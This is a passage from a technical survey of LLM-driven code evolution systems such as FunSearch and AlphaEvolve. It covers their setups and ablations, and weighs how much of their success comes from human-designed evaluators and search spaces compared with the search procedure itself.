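The temperature $T$ starts at 0.1, falls towards zero while the island collects 30,000 programs, and then resets. Even at 0.1, a group whose score is one point higher is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to be chosen. Each island therefore builds almost entirely on its best programs, so much of the variety has to come from keeping the islands separate. Every four hours the system wipes the five weakest islands and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island.

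The prompt leaves out `solve` and `evaluate`, so the model is given a series of scoring functions to continue but not the program that uses them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model makes little use of context about the problem and serves mainly as a source of varied, working code with an occasional interesting idea. Davis (2024) turns this into a criticism in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*. The team used Codey, a Google model for writing code, without further training. The experiments took on the order of a million samples from it.

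### How often it worked

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, 16 more than the previous record. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. At that rate, ten runs would have about a one in four chance of finding such a set, so the result depended on doing many runs as well as on the setup.

Ellenberg and colleagues later ran the same problem on much smaller budgets, using their own version of FunSearch. They tried seven language models with eight runs each. The best run reached 448, and the models' averages ranged from 348 to 390. These scores are all well above the starting 256 but far from 512. Giving a single run fifty times the budget didn't help, as the two long runs they report ended at 370 and 349.

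Ellenberg also tried starting FunSearch from priority functions chosen with mathematical knowledge, but this did not improve performance. On this problem, expertise helped in writing the skeleton but apparently not in choosing the initial program.

Bin packing means putting items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, placing each item as it arrives. For this problem, the team did start from a human method, "best fit", a standard rule that puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it. The skeleton places each item in the bin with the highest score, and the model rewrites the scoring function. On one family of test problems with 5,000 items, best fit used 3.98 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule used 0.68 per cent more than that minimum. All ten runs in a repeat test beat best fit, so this problem was much easier for the system than the eight-dimensional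 cap set.

### Ellenberg's symmetry

A cap set in eight dimensions is a single example. Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension. If $c_n$ is its size in $n$ dimensions, the capacity is

$$C = \sup_n c_n^{1/n},$$

so $c_n$ grows roughly like $C^n$. Any cap set gives a lower bound on $C$, but the record one gives only $512^{1/8} \approx 2.181$, and mathematicians had already proved a bound of 2.2180 by other means. They use admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into very large ones.

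An admissible set also consists of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2. Each vector has $w$ nonzero entries, and no two vectors have them in exactly the same positions. Any three vectors must have a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 0 and 1, or 0, 0 and 2. A complete admissible set, written $I(n, w)$, has one vector for every way of choosing $w$ positions out of $n$.

With a greedy skeleton much like the one above, FunSearch found a complete $I(12, 7)$, which has 792 vectors. That raised the lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

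The team then read the winning code. To find a version that was easier to follow, they changed the evaluator and continued the search. The new score was the size of the set minus one millionth of a point for every high-scoring vector that the greedy procedure rejected, so it favoured functions that described the set more directly. The resulting function compared only entries four or eight places apart. It therefore treated the twelve positions as four groups of three, and rotating the three entries within a group left the vector's score unchanged.

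Davis credits Ellenberg with spotting this symmetry, while the FunSearch paper says only that "we" noticed it. The team confirmed that the whole admissible set had the same symmetry, which fewer than one per cent of complete $I(12, 7)$ sets have.

They then rewrote the skeleton so that it could build only symmetric sets. A group of three entries can take 27 values, but in a symmetric set seven patterns are enough, because rotating them produces the others that can occur. Fifteen positions make five such groups, so the search covers $7^5 = 16{,}807$ patterns instead of $3^{15}$, or about 14 million, vectors, even before the number of nonzero entries is fixed. In this smaller space FunSearch found a complete $I(15, 10)$ and then a large incomplete set with 24 positions, which raised the lower bound to 2.2202. The best upper bound is 2.756, so the true value remains very uncertain. According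 to Ellenberg, the mathematician Naslund has since improved on FunSearch's lower bound.

More than four fifths of the improvement, 0.0018 out of 0.0022, came after a person had narrowed the search space. The person deserves only part of the credit for that share, because the idea came from code that FunSearch had written. But the narrowing was necessary for at least one of the results. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* includes a comparison in which FunSearch failed to find a complete $I(15, 10)$ without the symmetry.

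In the same comparison, a conventional solver got no further than $I(11, 7)$, even with constraints that a mathematician had worked out by hand. FunSearch found $I(12, 7)$ without being given those constraints or the symmetry.

### Removing parts of FunSearch

The team also ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of the system at a time. They ran each version five times on the task of finding a complete $I(15, 10)$, which has 3,003 vectors, using the skeleton that builds only symmetric sets.

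| Version | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| Full system | 2 |
| One earlier program in the prompt instead of two | 1 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 |
| No evolution: the same original prompt every time | 0 |
| No skeleton | 0 |
| StarCoder, a freely available model, in place of Codey | 0 |
| Hand-designed random mutations in place of a language model | 0 |

Five runs are too few to rank these versions by how often they succeed. A system that succeeds in 40 per cent of runs will fail all five about 8 per cent of the time. The average size of the best set is a better guide, and on that measure Romera-Paredes and colleagues single out the skeleton and evolution as particularly important.

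The "no skeleton" version still kept most of the human contribution. The model had to write code that ordered all the vectors, and a human-written greedy procedure then built the set from that ordering. The experiment shows that asking the model for a scoring function works better than asking for an ordered list, but nobody tested what the model could do without any human-written construction.

For the random mutations, people wrote a list of operations, such as addition, remainders and logarithms, along with rules for inserting, changing and deleting them. They tuned this list so it could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, but kept finding operations it lacked. After more than 50 million programs, every run was at least 240 vectors short of a complete set.

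How bad that result is depends on the starting point. Davis obtained the figures for FunSearch's best run from a FunSearch developer. The initial function left the set 1,161 vectors short, so random mutation closed up to 79 per cent of the gap. FunSearch closed 60 per cent of it with its first 840 language-model calls and 94 per cent after about 88,500, but needed 1.7 million calls to finish.

The language model made the search far quicker, and only versions that used one came closer than 240 vectors. Crude random edits inside this skeleton could still get most of the way. The team had expected these edits to do worse, and took the result as a sign that the skeleton and the evolutionary procedure contribute a lot.

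### What AlphaEvolve leaves open

AlphaEvolve gives the model much more of the program to work on. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, list the differences from FunSearch:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it rewrites | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to score a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
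| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small ones, with no benefit from larger | The strongest available, which do help |
| Prompt | Earlier solutions only | Detailed context and feedback as well |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

To prepare a task, a person puts markers around the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The marked code is the initial program, which has to run but can be as simple as a function that returns a constant. The rest of the code is the skeleton. The person also writes an `evaluate` function that returns one or more scores, with higher meaning better.

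The paper illustrates this with a program that trains an image classifier. The markers enclose the network and the list of hyperparameter values to try, and `evaluate` lies outside them. In the sample reply, the model proposes increasing the network's main blocks from three to six and changing the training method, both of which DARTS fixed in advance. The example only shows the format, and Novikov and colleagues report no accuracy gain from it.

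AlphaEvolve's loop resembles FunSearch's. It prompts a language model with earlier programs from a database, and the model returns edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. A fast Gemini model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ideas.

People can add equations, instructions or entire research papers to the prompt. They can also have a model write part of the prompt or grade programs on qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity. To save time, they can run the harder tests only on programs that do well on the easier ones.

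A person first has to decide what the system should evolve. To find a good arrangement of points, for example, AlphaEvolve can evolve the list of coordinates directly, or a function that constructs the arrangement from scratch, as FunSearch does. It can also evolve a search algorithm that looks for a good arrangement within a time limit, or evolve arrangements and search algorithms together. Novikov and colleagues suspect that construction functions suit highly symmetric answers and that search algorithms suit irregular ones.

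AlphaEvolve's developers mostly had it write search algorithms for a set of more than 50 mathematical problems. Each new algorithm received the best construction so far and a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early algorithms tended to make large gains from a poor start, and later ones made fine adjustments. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent of the problems and beat it on about 20 per cent. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one; the previous record was 592. The starting constructions were simple or random, but outside mathematicians had suggested most of the problems that gave new results and advised on how to formulate them.

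The engineering applications often kept FunSearch's division of labour. To assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, AlphaEvolve started with the existing function for scoring each machine for each job and evolved a new one. The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google's scheduler applies the function only to machines that can run the job, so a poor function would waste capacity but couldn't put a job where it doesn't fit. The new function recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources.

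In another case, AlphaEvolve rewrote the rules for dividing a large matrix multiplication into pieces, without changing the multiplication itself. This made the operation 23 per cent faster on average and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's language model, by 1 per cent.

### Multiplying 4 by 4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's most famous early result is a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. For the next 56 years, nobody found a method for real or complex numbers that took fewer multiplications and also extended to larger matrices.

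Researchers treat this as a problem about a three-dimensional table of numbers, or tensor, $\mathcal{T}$. It records which products of entries from the two matrices go into each entry of the answer. A method with $R$ multiplications corresponds to a way of writing the table as a sum of $R$ simple pieces:

$$\mathcal{T} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r \otimes v_r \otimes w_r.$$

Here $u_r$ and $v_r$ define the weighted sums of entries from the first and second matrix to multiply together, and $w_r$ defines where to add the product in the output matrix. For 4 by 4 matrices, each vector has 16 entries, so a method with 48 multiplications consists of $48 \times 3 \times 16 = 2{,}304$ numbers.

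People supplied this formulation and a standard program for finding the numbers. The program has a routine that picks random initial values, a function that computes the reconstruction error (the difference between the two sides of the equation), and Adam, a common gradient descent optimiser, which reduces that error.

They also wrote the evaluator, which ran each new version of the program from many random starting points, on matrices of several sizes, and recorded the lowest $R$ it reached and how often it got there. Gradient descent normally gives only approximate answers, so the evaluator rounded every number to the nearest whole or half number to make sure the final method was exact. The prompt asked the model for programs that produce nearly whole numbers.

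AlphaEvolve changed almost every part of the solver over 15 successive edits. It switched to a variant of Adam that keeps the numbers from growing too large, and made the initial values smaller. It added random noise in several places to help the solver explore. It also added terms to the error function, one of which pulls the numbers towards whole and half values. The hyperparameter list grew from two entries to 13.

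AlphaEvolve could make that last change because it was free to edit the code. It invented new settings, wrote the code that used them, and gave each a range of values to try. Searching the original fixed list could only have found better values for the initial scale and the learning rate.

The result still reflects human guidance. The model worked out how to write the term that favours whole and half numbers, but people had already asked for this preference in the prompt and rewarded it through the rounding rule.

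For the 4 by 4 case, the initial program was simple. For some other sizes, the researchers added their own ideas to it, such as randomness or an evolutionary method, and got better results. Across the 54 combinations of matrix sizes they tried, AlphaEvolve beat the best known method on 14, matched it on 38 and fell short on 2.

### Removing parts of AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on matrix multiplication and on the sphere problem, with three runs for each version. In the version without full-file evolution, AlphaEvolve could edit only the error function of the matrix solver, and it did worse than the full system on the same computing budget. They describe every component's contribution as significant, but present the results only as curves and don't give numbers for how much performance fell in each case.

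This is direct evidence that a wider search space helped, and it fits the edits behind the 4 by 4 result, many of which lay outside the error function. The evidence is limited because the initial program had a plain optimiser and plain initial values, and an expert who improved those parts by hand might have removed some of the advantage. The experiment also compared only a large editable region with a small one. It did not include a fixed-list search over the solver's settings, so it does not show how either would do against ordinary tuning.

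FunSearch's ablation had seemed to show the opposite, since the model did better there when people gave it a narrower job. One possible reason is that AlphaEvolve uses stronger models. Romera-Paredes and colleagues worried that a model asked to rewrite routine code would have more chances to break the program, and that risk is smaller with stronger models. The tasks also differ. A greedy procedure may already suit admissible sets well, while a basic gradient solver leaves plenty to fix. Neither paper has an experiment that separates these explanations.

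AlphaEvolve's other ablations removed the extra context from the prompt, the model-written parts of the prompt, or the stronger language model. Another removed evolution, so the model received the same initial program every time. All of them did worse than the full system. The version without evolution is the closest thing in either paper to random search, and it did worse than the full system in both. But the initial program was deliberately simple on these tasks, and a model that always starts from it can't build on a good idea it has found.

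The table compares what people supply in the two systems with what they supplied in NASNet and DARTS.

| Part | NAS (NASNet, DARTS) | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate space | People list the operations and the rules for connecting them | People choose one function and its inputs; the model writes any code inside it | People mark the editable blocks and choose the kind of object to evolve; the model writes any code inside the blocks |
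| Fixed code | People write the template that repeats the cell, and the training recipe | People write the `solve` function | People write everything outside the marked blocks |
| Starting point | No finished design: NASNet starts with an untrained controller, DARTS with a mixture of all operations | People write a first function, often a trivial one, or supply a standard method | People supply a working program, from a bare outline to code already in use |
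| Objective | People choose accuracy on a set of examples | People choose one score, such as the size of a set | People choose one or more scores |
| Evaluator | People write the code that trains and tests each candidate | People write it | People write it, and can have a language model grade some qualities |

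## Three views on whether code editing escapes the finding

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that people still set up code evolution. Some believe a system that writes code has escaped the 2019 finding that NAS owed most of its success to human choices. Others believe people now have the same influence through other parts of the setup. A third group accepts that people frame the task and thinks this is a good division of work.

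### A search without a list

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, made an early case that code editing escapes the finding. They wanted to automate the design of programs that call a language model several times, for example to draft an answer, criticise it and choose among revised drafts. Earlier methods searched over only part of such a program. One of them, PromptBreeder, rewrites the prompts, so it can never find a program with a different sequence of steps. Hu and colleagues instead let a language model write the whole design in Python. Python is Turing complete, meaning it can express any computation a computer can carry out, given enough time and memory. A search over code can therefore "theoretically" discover any possible design.

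In the notation used earlier, every design in a fixed list $A$ also exists as a program, so $A$ is a subset of a larger space $A'$, and

$$\max_{a \in A'} f(a) \ge \max_{a \in A} f(a).$$

Editing code instead of choosing from the list can't lower the best available score, and it may raise it. In the invented photograph example, a system that edits code could write the 16-layer network missing from the table.

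The system that Hu and colleagues built keeps an archive of designs and their scores. A language model reads the archive, describes a new idea in words, writes the code and checks twice that the idea is novel. The system then tests the design on validation questions and adds it to the archive. After 30 rounds, the best designs had these scores on separate test questions:

| Task | Best hand-made design | Search over prompts only | Search over code |
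|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (F1 score, out of 100) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics (% correct) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| Mixed subjects (% correct) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science (% correct) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The advantage of code over prompts is large for reading and mathematics, but within the margin of error for the other two. The two methods also search in different ways, so the wider space may not explain all of the advantage. Hu and colleagues also supplied part of the code themselves, a framework of under 100 lines in which the model fills in a single function, as it does in FunSearch.

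Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026) make the same argument against NAS in *AutoResearch-RL*. They object that NAS draws its networks from a "hand-crafted grammar" and holds the training recipe constant, so they let an agent edit the entire training script. Their experimental results are hard to trust, because they report fine-tuning a Claude model whose weights Anthropic does not release. But their argument is good, because Yang and colleagues found that the training recipe affected accuracy much more than the search did. A system that can edit the training script can search over the recipes that NAS left out.

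Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, has made the boldest claims for this approach. In March 2026 he released *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small project where an AI agent tries to improve the training of a language model. The agent edits one file, which contains the model and the training loop, and "everything is fair game" within it. A person edits a page of instructions for the agent. The agent may not change another file, which holds the data preparation and the evaluator. Each experiment trains for exactly five minutes, so the agent can run about twelve an hour.

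Critics replied that autoresearch was just AutoML (automated machine learning), the older field that includes NAS. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy answered that NAS was "totally useless by comparison", because autoresearch has a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet. Writing arbitrary code widens the search space. Learning from experiments and using the internet improve the search procedure, which had added little in the DARTS space. Karpathy is therefore also assuming that a better search procedure helps more when the space is wide.

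His eventual aim is for many agents to "emulate a research community", with people contributing "on the edges" if they wish. But he says the metric must be reasonably efficient to evaluate or have a more efficient stand-in, so even on this view somebody has to have a number to optimise.

### Why a model can search where random changes fail

A search space can contain an excellent program that no practical search will find. If one attempt in a hundred produces a good program, a 95 per cent chance of success takes about 300 attempts, or 25 hours of autoresearch. If only one in a million does, it takes about three million attempts, or 28 years. Jain and colleagues prove that their system converges on the best score it can reach, but they assume that every experiment has a positive chance of improving on the best so far. Their proof depends largely on that assumption, and Turing completeness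 gives no reason to believe that the chance is large enough for a search to succeed in a practical amount of time.

Searching over programs isn't new either. Genetic programming, which evolves programs through small random changes, long predates language models. It is difficult because most changes to code are useless. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) points out that a method that alters code one character at a time has a huge number of possible edits, few of which do anything meaningful.

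Language models trained on code learn which edits tend to make sense, because their training data includes many successive versions of programs. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) were early to see the use of this. In *Evolution through Large Models*, they argue that such models can "approximate likely changes that humans would make", and they use one in an evolutionary search for Python programs that build simulated walking robots, a task absent from the model's original training data. The search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs. Hu and colleagues argue similarly for searching over ordinary code rather than specially designed spaces such as graphs, because models have learned much more about code than about a newly invented format.

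FunSearch's ablations support this, since the search went much faster with a language model than with hand-designed random edits inside the same skeleton.

The case for escape is therefore stronger when it rests on both claims, that code removes the list and that the model's knowledge makes the resulting space small enough to search.

### People still decide what counts as an answer

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, has argued the opposing case in two reviews, the first of which is about FunSearch. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had said that fixing the skeleton leaves FunSearch the part that is usually hardest to come up with. Davis thinks that inventing a good new skeleton is much harder than inventing a new priority function, and more likely to go wrong, and that this is why the model isn't asked to do it.

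Davis also imagines replacing FunSearch's language model with an AI that has superhuman mathematical ability and could answer the cap set question outright. The AI would have no opportunity to do so, because the prompt never mentions cap sets. Davis concludes that FunSearch's success is no evidence that its model understands mathematics.

In the review, Davis gives Ellenberg 99.99 per cent of the credit for discovering and using the symmetry, but acknowledges that this was possible only because FunSearch's output is readable code.

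AlphaEvolve addresses part of this criticism, because people can describe the problem in its prompt and let it rewrite far more of the program. In a second review, *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) calls the drop from millions of samples to thousands "remarkable and unexpected" and is also impressed by the computing savings at Google. In the earlier review, Davis saw "essentially zero reason" to expect FunSearch or any related technique to help with pressing engineering problems, a view that now looks too pessimistic.

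The remaining doubt is about undisclosed human work. AlphaEvolve lets users choose many settings, such as what to put in the prompt and how to stage the tests. Its developers did not publish how many combinations they tried, how many hours people spent, or which problems yielded nothing new. Davis says that without this information, one can't tell how powerful the system is "out of the box". If someone tried several formulations of a problem and kept the one that worked, that person did some of the searching, much as the designers of RegNet did.

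Gideoni and colleagues reply directly to the argument from Turing completeness. Hu and colleagues, among others, describe code search as open-ended, meaning that it can keep producing new kinds of things without a fixed limit. Gideoni and colleagues call what existing systems do a "confined form of open-endedness", because these systems search freely within a human-written setup but never change it.

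A little notation shows why this matters. Suppose the evaluator accepts objects $x$ from a set $X$ and gives them scores $g(x)$. A program $p$ outputs some object $x(p)$ in that set, and so

$$\max_p\, g(x(p)) \le \max_{x \in X} g(x).$$

The program can be anything, but its score can't exceed that of the best object in $X$, and the person who formulates the problem chooses $X$. In FunSearch's cap set problem, $X$ contains only the cap sets that a greedy procedure can build from scores fixed in advance. In one of AlphaEvolve's problems, $X$ is a class of mathematical functions. Gideoni and colleagues enlarged that class, which improved the result more than any search method had within the original class.

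This refutes the claim that code search has no human-made limit, but it doesn't show that the limit always makes the result worse. When the task is to pack circles into a square, the evaluator accepts every valid packing, so the best possible answer is in $X$. In such cases, humans influence only how easily the system finds good answers, through the initial program and the prompt.

### People choose what, the system works out how

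Novikov and colleagues, who developed AlphaEvolve, acknowledge that people still have a role in the process. In their overview diagram, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". They call the automated evaluator a key advantage but also a limitation, because it rules out tasks that need manual experiments.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, develop this position most fully. Their subject is systems research, which designs the software that runs networks, databases and data centres. They divide a typical project into five stages:

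1. Formulate the problem.
2. Build a way to evaluate solutions, often a simulator.
3. Design a solution.
4. Test it against existing methods.
5. Write the paper.

Code evolution automates the third and fourth stages and, in their view, leaves the others as hard as before. They think systems research is unusually well suited to it. Researchers can test whether a new scheduling rule is faster by timing it on recorded workloads. It is also easy to check that the rule still schedules every job, and the code that needs to change is often short.

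In one of their practical examples, a data centre has to distribute the many sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts language model, called experts, across its processors so that none is overloaded. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, found a way to reassign the experts five times as fast as the best method Cheng and colleagues compared it with. Most of the case studies took a few hours and cost at most tens of dollars. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, covers ten tasks and reports a thirteenfold speed-up on this one. Code evolution did not improve on the published method for one of the ten, cutting the cost of moving data between clouds.

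Cheng and colleagues asked 31 doctoral students how they spend their time. Designing algorithms took 21.5 per cent and evaluating them 20.1 per cent. If this division of labour let AI reduce both to zero and the other work took as long as before, a project would take 58.4 per cent of its current time, so research would go about 1.7 times as fast. This is a rough estimate from a small survey at one university, and it leaves out any improvement in the quality of the solutions. But it shows how much the stages left to humans could limit the pace of research, even if the rest were perfectly automated.

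Cheng and colleagues expect researchers to become more like academic advisers, who choose problems, suggest starting points and judge results. They don't think this will reduce the number of researchers, because the supply of open problems is practically endless. They also expect systems like these to improve themselves and so speed up discovery further, so their view is closer to Karpathy's than their division of labour might suggest.

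The line between "what" and "how" is less clear than the slogan implies. In AlphaEvolve, people decide whether to evolve a construction or a search algorithm, which is surely part of the "how". They also choose the starting point, and Cheng and colleagues found that a better one can lead to a worse result. One of their problems was to finish a job by a deadline using cheap cloud machines that can become unavailable at any time. The search did better starting from a simple greedy rule than from a stronger published method, because the stronger method kept it from exploring. Advice can also make results worse. In a problem about ordering database transactions, hints about batching them steered the search towards poor designs, and without the hints OpenEvolve found a rule that was 30 per cent faster.

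The objective can also be hard to specify. For the expert-balancing problem, Cheng and colleagues struggled to decide how to weigh an even load against the time taken to compute it. They suggest that future systems could show a researcher pairs of solutions and infer a formula for the objective from the researcher's choices, so people would still supply the preferences.

### Is a taste for human-like code a human restriction?

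Language models learn to program from code that people have written, so the knowledge that makes code searchable comes from people. One could therefore argue that the human-designed search space survives as the model's learned estimate of which programs are worth writing. Leleu and colleagues' set $\mathcal{W}$, the programs that match what a model has learned about plausible algorithms, would then be the successor to NASNet's thirteen operations.

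There is good evidence for this. Lehman and colleagues say models help because they imitate human edits. Davis describes FunSearch as a search among neighbouring programs, where the model's "idiosyncratic measure of similarity" determines what counts as a neighbour, and presumes that the model favours code resembling its training data. OpenEvolve arrived at the best published method for one version of the transaction problem, and Cheng and colleagues think the model had probably seen the paper. In AgentNAS, three language models designed seed networks for Darcy Flow and all chose the same general type.

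The opposite view is that a language model makes unusual programs unlikely but does not rule them out, whereas DARTS can never produce a network outside its list, however long the search runs. The scores of earlier programs in the prompt can also raise the chance of an unusual program. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can reach programs "substantially different" in syntax and function from those it started with.

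The preference is also much broader than any one designer's. Cheng and colleagues report that, for the expert-balancing problem, GPT-5 used Hamilton's apportionment, a rule for dividing legislative seats in proportion to population, to decide how many copies of each expert to make. A data-centre specialist might well not have thought of it. When Cheng and colleagues changed the transaction problem so that the known method was no longer the obvious answer, OpenEvolve found a new algorithm whose schedules finished in 34 per cent less time.

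However, a program that the model would write once in a trillion attempts is as unreachable in practice as one missing from a list. The learned preference therefore restricts any search for designs unlike anything people have written, and the restriction is severe when the search budget is small.

Code editing differs from NAS in how much human work each new problem requires. Researchers built the NASNet space for image recognition, whereas nobody prepared GPT-5's knowledge of apportionment for use in data centres. The model draws on a great deal of past human work, as any human researcher does, but it doesn't need an expert to design a new search space for each problem. Its learned preference comes close to the NAS case only when the training data already contain a good answer, as they may have for transaction scheduling.

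### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about emphasis, since everyone here accepts that people currently write the evaluator. The rest turns on four questions of fact:

1. How much does an elaborate search procedure add when the language model, prompt, initial program and evaluator stay the same? If it adds little, code evolution has repeated the 2019 result, and credit for its successes belongs mostly to the model and the setup.
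2. How much does free code editing add over a fixed-list search on the same problem with the same budget? The case for escape requires a clear advantage, from changes that the list could not have expressed.
3. Who writes the evaluator, and what happens when it is wrong? A division of labour works well if people can state what they want in code. It works badly if the system finds high-scoring programs that nobody wanted.
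4. Can a model frame the problem? In the information-theory research that *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) surveys, people formulated or selected the important questions, though the survey does not treat this as a limit on future systems. If models can do it well, the human contribution that Davis and Gideoni and colleagues describe is temporary, and the advisory role that Cheng and colleagues foresee for researchers may be temporary too.

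## What the search procedure adds when the setup is held fixed

Papers on code evolution, like early papers on NAS, have seldom compared an elaborate search procedure with a plain one on equal terms. Gideoni and colleagues did so in 2026, giving an established code-evolution system and two very simple methods the same prompts, family of language models and budget.

### Two plain ways to search

The simpler method, independent sampling, sends the same prompt to the model repeatedly. The prompt describes the problem and includes the code that checks an answer. Each reply is a complete program, which may run for up to five minutes. The method scores up to 2,000 programs, none of which influences any other, and keeps the best.

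Conditioned sampling generates 20 programs with the model, picks three at random from those that ran without error, adds them and their scores to the prompt, and generates 20 more. After ten rounds it starts again without any earlier programs, up to six times in all. It doesn't favour high-scoring programs when it picks the three, so it lacks the selection one expects of an evolutionary search.

Google DeepMind has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so Gideoni and colleagues compared these simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. ShinkaEvolve keeps an archive of programs on several islands, rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones, and adjusts how often it calls each of several language models. It has tens of settings, whereas conditioned sampling has three and independent sampling has none. With default settings, ShinkaEvolve was not competitive with the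 simple methods, so the team tuned a few settings. One of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with the runs.

### Nine mathematical problems

All nine problems come from the AlphaEvolve paper. Five involve finding a function or a set of whole numbers that gives a tight bound on a mathematical constant, and four involve finding a good arrangement of points, spheres or circles. Each method had a budget of 20 dollars per problem for Google's Gemini 2.5 models, enough for ShinkaEvolve to produce 500 to 800 programs. The last column gives AlphaEvolve's published results, which probably took a much larger budget and more expert advice.

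| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
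| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Largest to smallest distance, 16 points | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central one, 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

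All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, conditioned sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four and lost on three, while independent sampling won two and lost five. Conditioned sampling was about level with ShinkaEvolve, and independent sampling was somewhat behind. Giving the model earlier programs to work from seems to help, but these results show no further benefit from the archive, the islands and the rest of ShinkaEvolve's search procedure.

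The sphere problem is weak evidence either way. All three methods stopped far short of even the earlier record of 592, so their order at around 400 spheres is a poor guide to which would do best with enough money to reach the record. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets, and point to later work on formal proofs in which a very simple pipeline was competitive at hundreds of dollars per experiment. Their own budget is at least normal for the field, since ShinkaEvolve's developers spent about 12 dollars on their circle-packing run.

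A more serious limit is that the team had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how much single runs can mislead by running three search procedures 40 times each on five tasks, with the same model (GPT-5 mini), the same evaluator and 200 steps per run. On a task about moving data cheaply between clouds, EvoX had the worst average result per run but the best top result across 40 runs. The ranking also changed on a Heilbronn problem.

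Oved and colleagues did find differences between procedures. On the 26-circle problem, single runs averaged 2.547 with OpenEvolve and 2.614 with EvoX. The gap shrank from 0.067 to 0.013 for the best of 40 runs from each. A better procedure can therefore make a single run more reliable, but it matters less to people who can do many runs.

So the results on the nine problems can rule out a large and general advantage for ShinkaEvolve, though they can't rank the three methods. Results from other fields agree. *AutoAssumption* (2026) describes a test in which three elaborate systems improved the same compression algorithm for language models, using the same model, evaluator and budget. They ended at 79.3, 79.7 and 78.5 points, averaged over three repeats. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), every search architecture tested scored between 0.857 and 0.877 on held-out data. Neither comparison includes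 a method as simple as independent sampling, but both suggest that designers gain little by replacing one elaborate procedure with another.

### The uncertainty inequality

When different procedures all stop at the same score, they may have reached the best score the search space allows. Gideoni and colleagues tested this idea on the uncertainty inequality by changing the problem formulation.

The inequality concerns a function $f$ and its Fourier transform $\hat f$, which describes $f$ as a mixture of waves. Suppose that $f$ is symmetric about zero and that neither $f$ nor $\hat f$ is positive at zero. Let $A(f)$ be the distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative. The distances for $f$ and $\hat f$ can't both be very small, and the problem asks for the largest constant $C$ such that

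$$A(f)\,A(\hat f) \ge C$$

for every such function. Any one function gives an upper bound on $C$, so a search looks for a function that makes the product small.

AlphaEvolve used a formulation from *Hermite polynomials, linear flows on the torus, and an uncertainty principle* (2016). It builds $f$ from a standard family of polynomials, the Hermite polynomials $H_{4n}$:

$$f(x) = e^{-\pi x^2} \sum_{n=0}^{N} \alpha_n H_{4n}(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x).$$

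Every function of this form equals its own Fourier transform, so one distance is enough to compute the product. The coefficients $\alpha_n$ must also make $f(0)=0$, so the others determine one of them. The original formulation has $N=3$, so a candidate program has only three numbers to choose. The mathematicians had found a bound of 0.3523 by adjusting these numbers on a computer. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all improved it to 0.3521.

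Gideoni and colleagues then made two changes by hand. They raised $N$ from 3 to 7, which leaves seven numbers to choose and allows polynomials of degree 28 instead of 12. They also divided each polynomial $H_n$ by $2^n$, its leading coefficient in the usual convention, because such large values (about 268 million at degree 28) made the calculation unstable. This rescaling adds no new functions, since a different $\alpha_n$ can always make up for it, but it makes the larger class practical to search.

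With the new formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, again for $20 each. Search within the old class had lowered the bound by 0.0002, and the reformulation lowered it by another 0.0039, about twenty times as much. The choice of search procedure made no visible difference before or after the reformulation.

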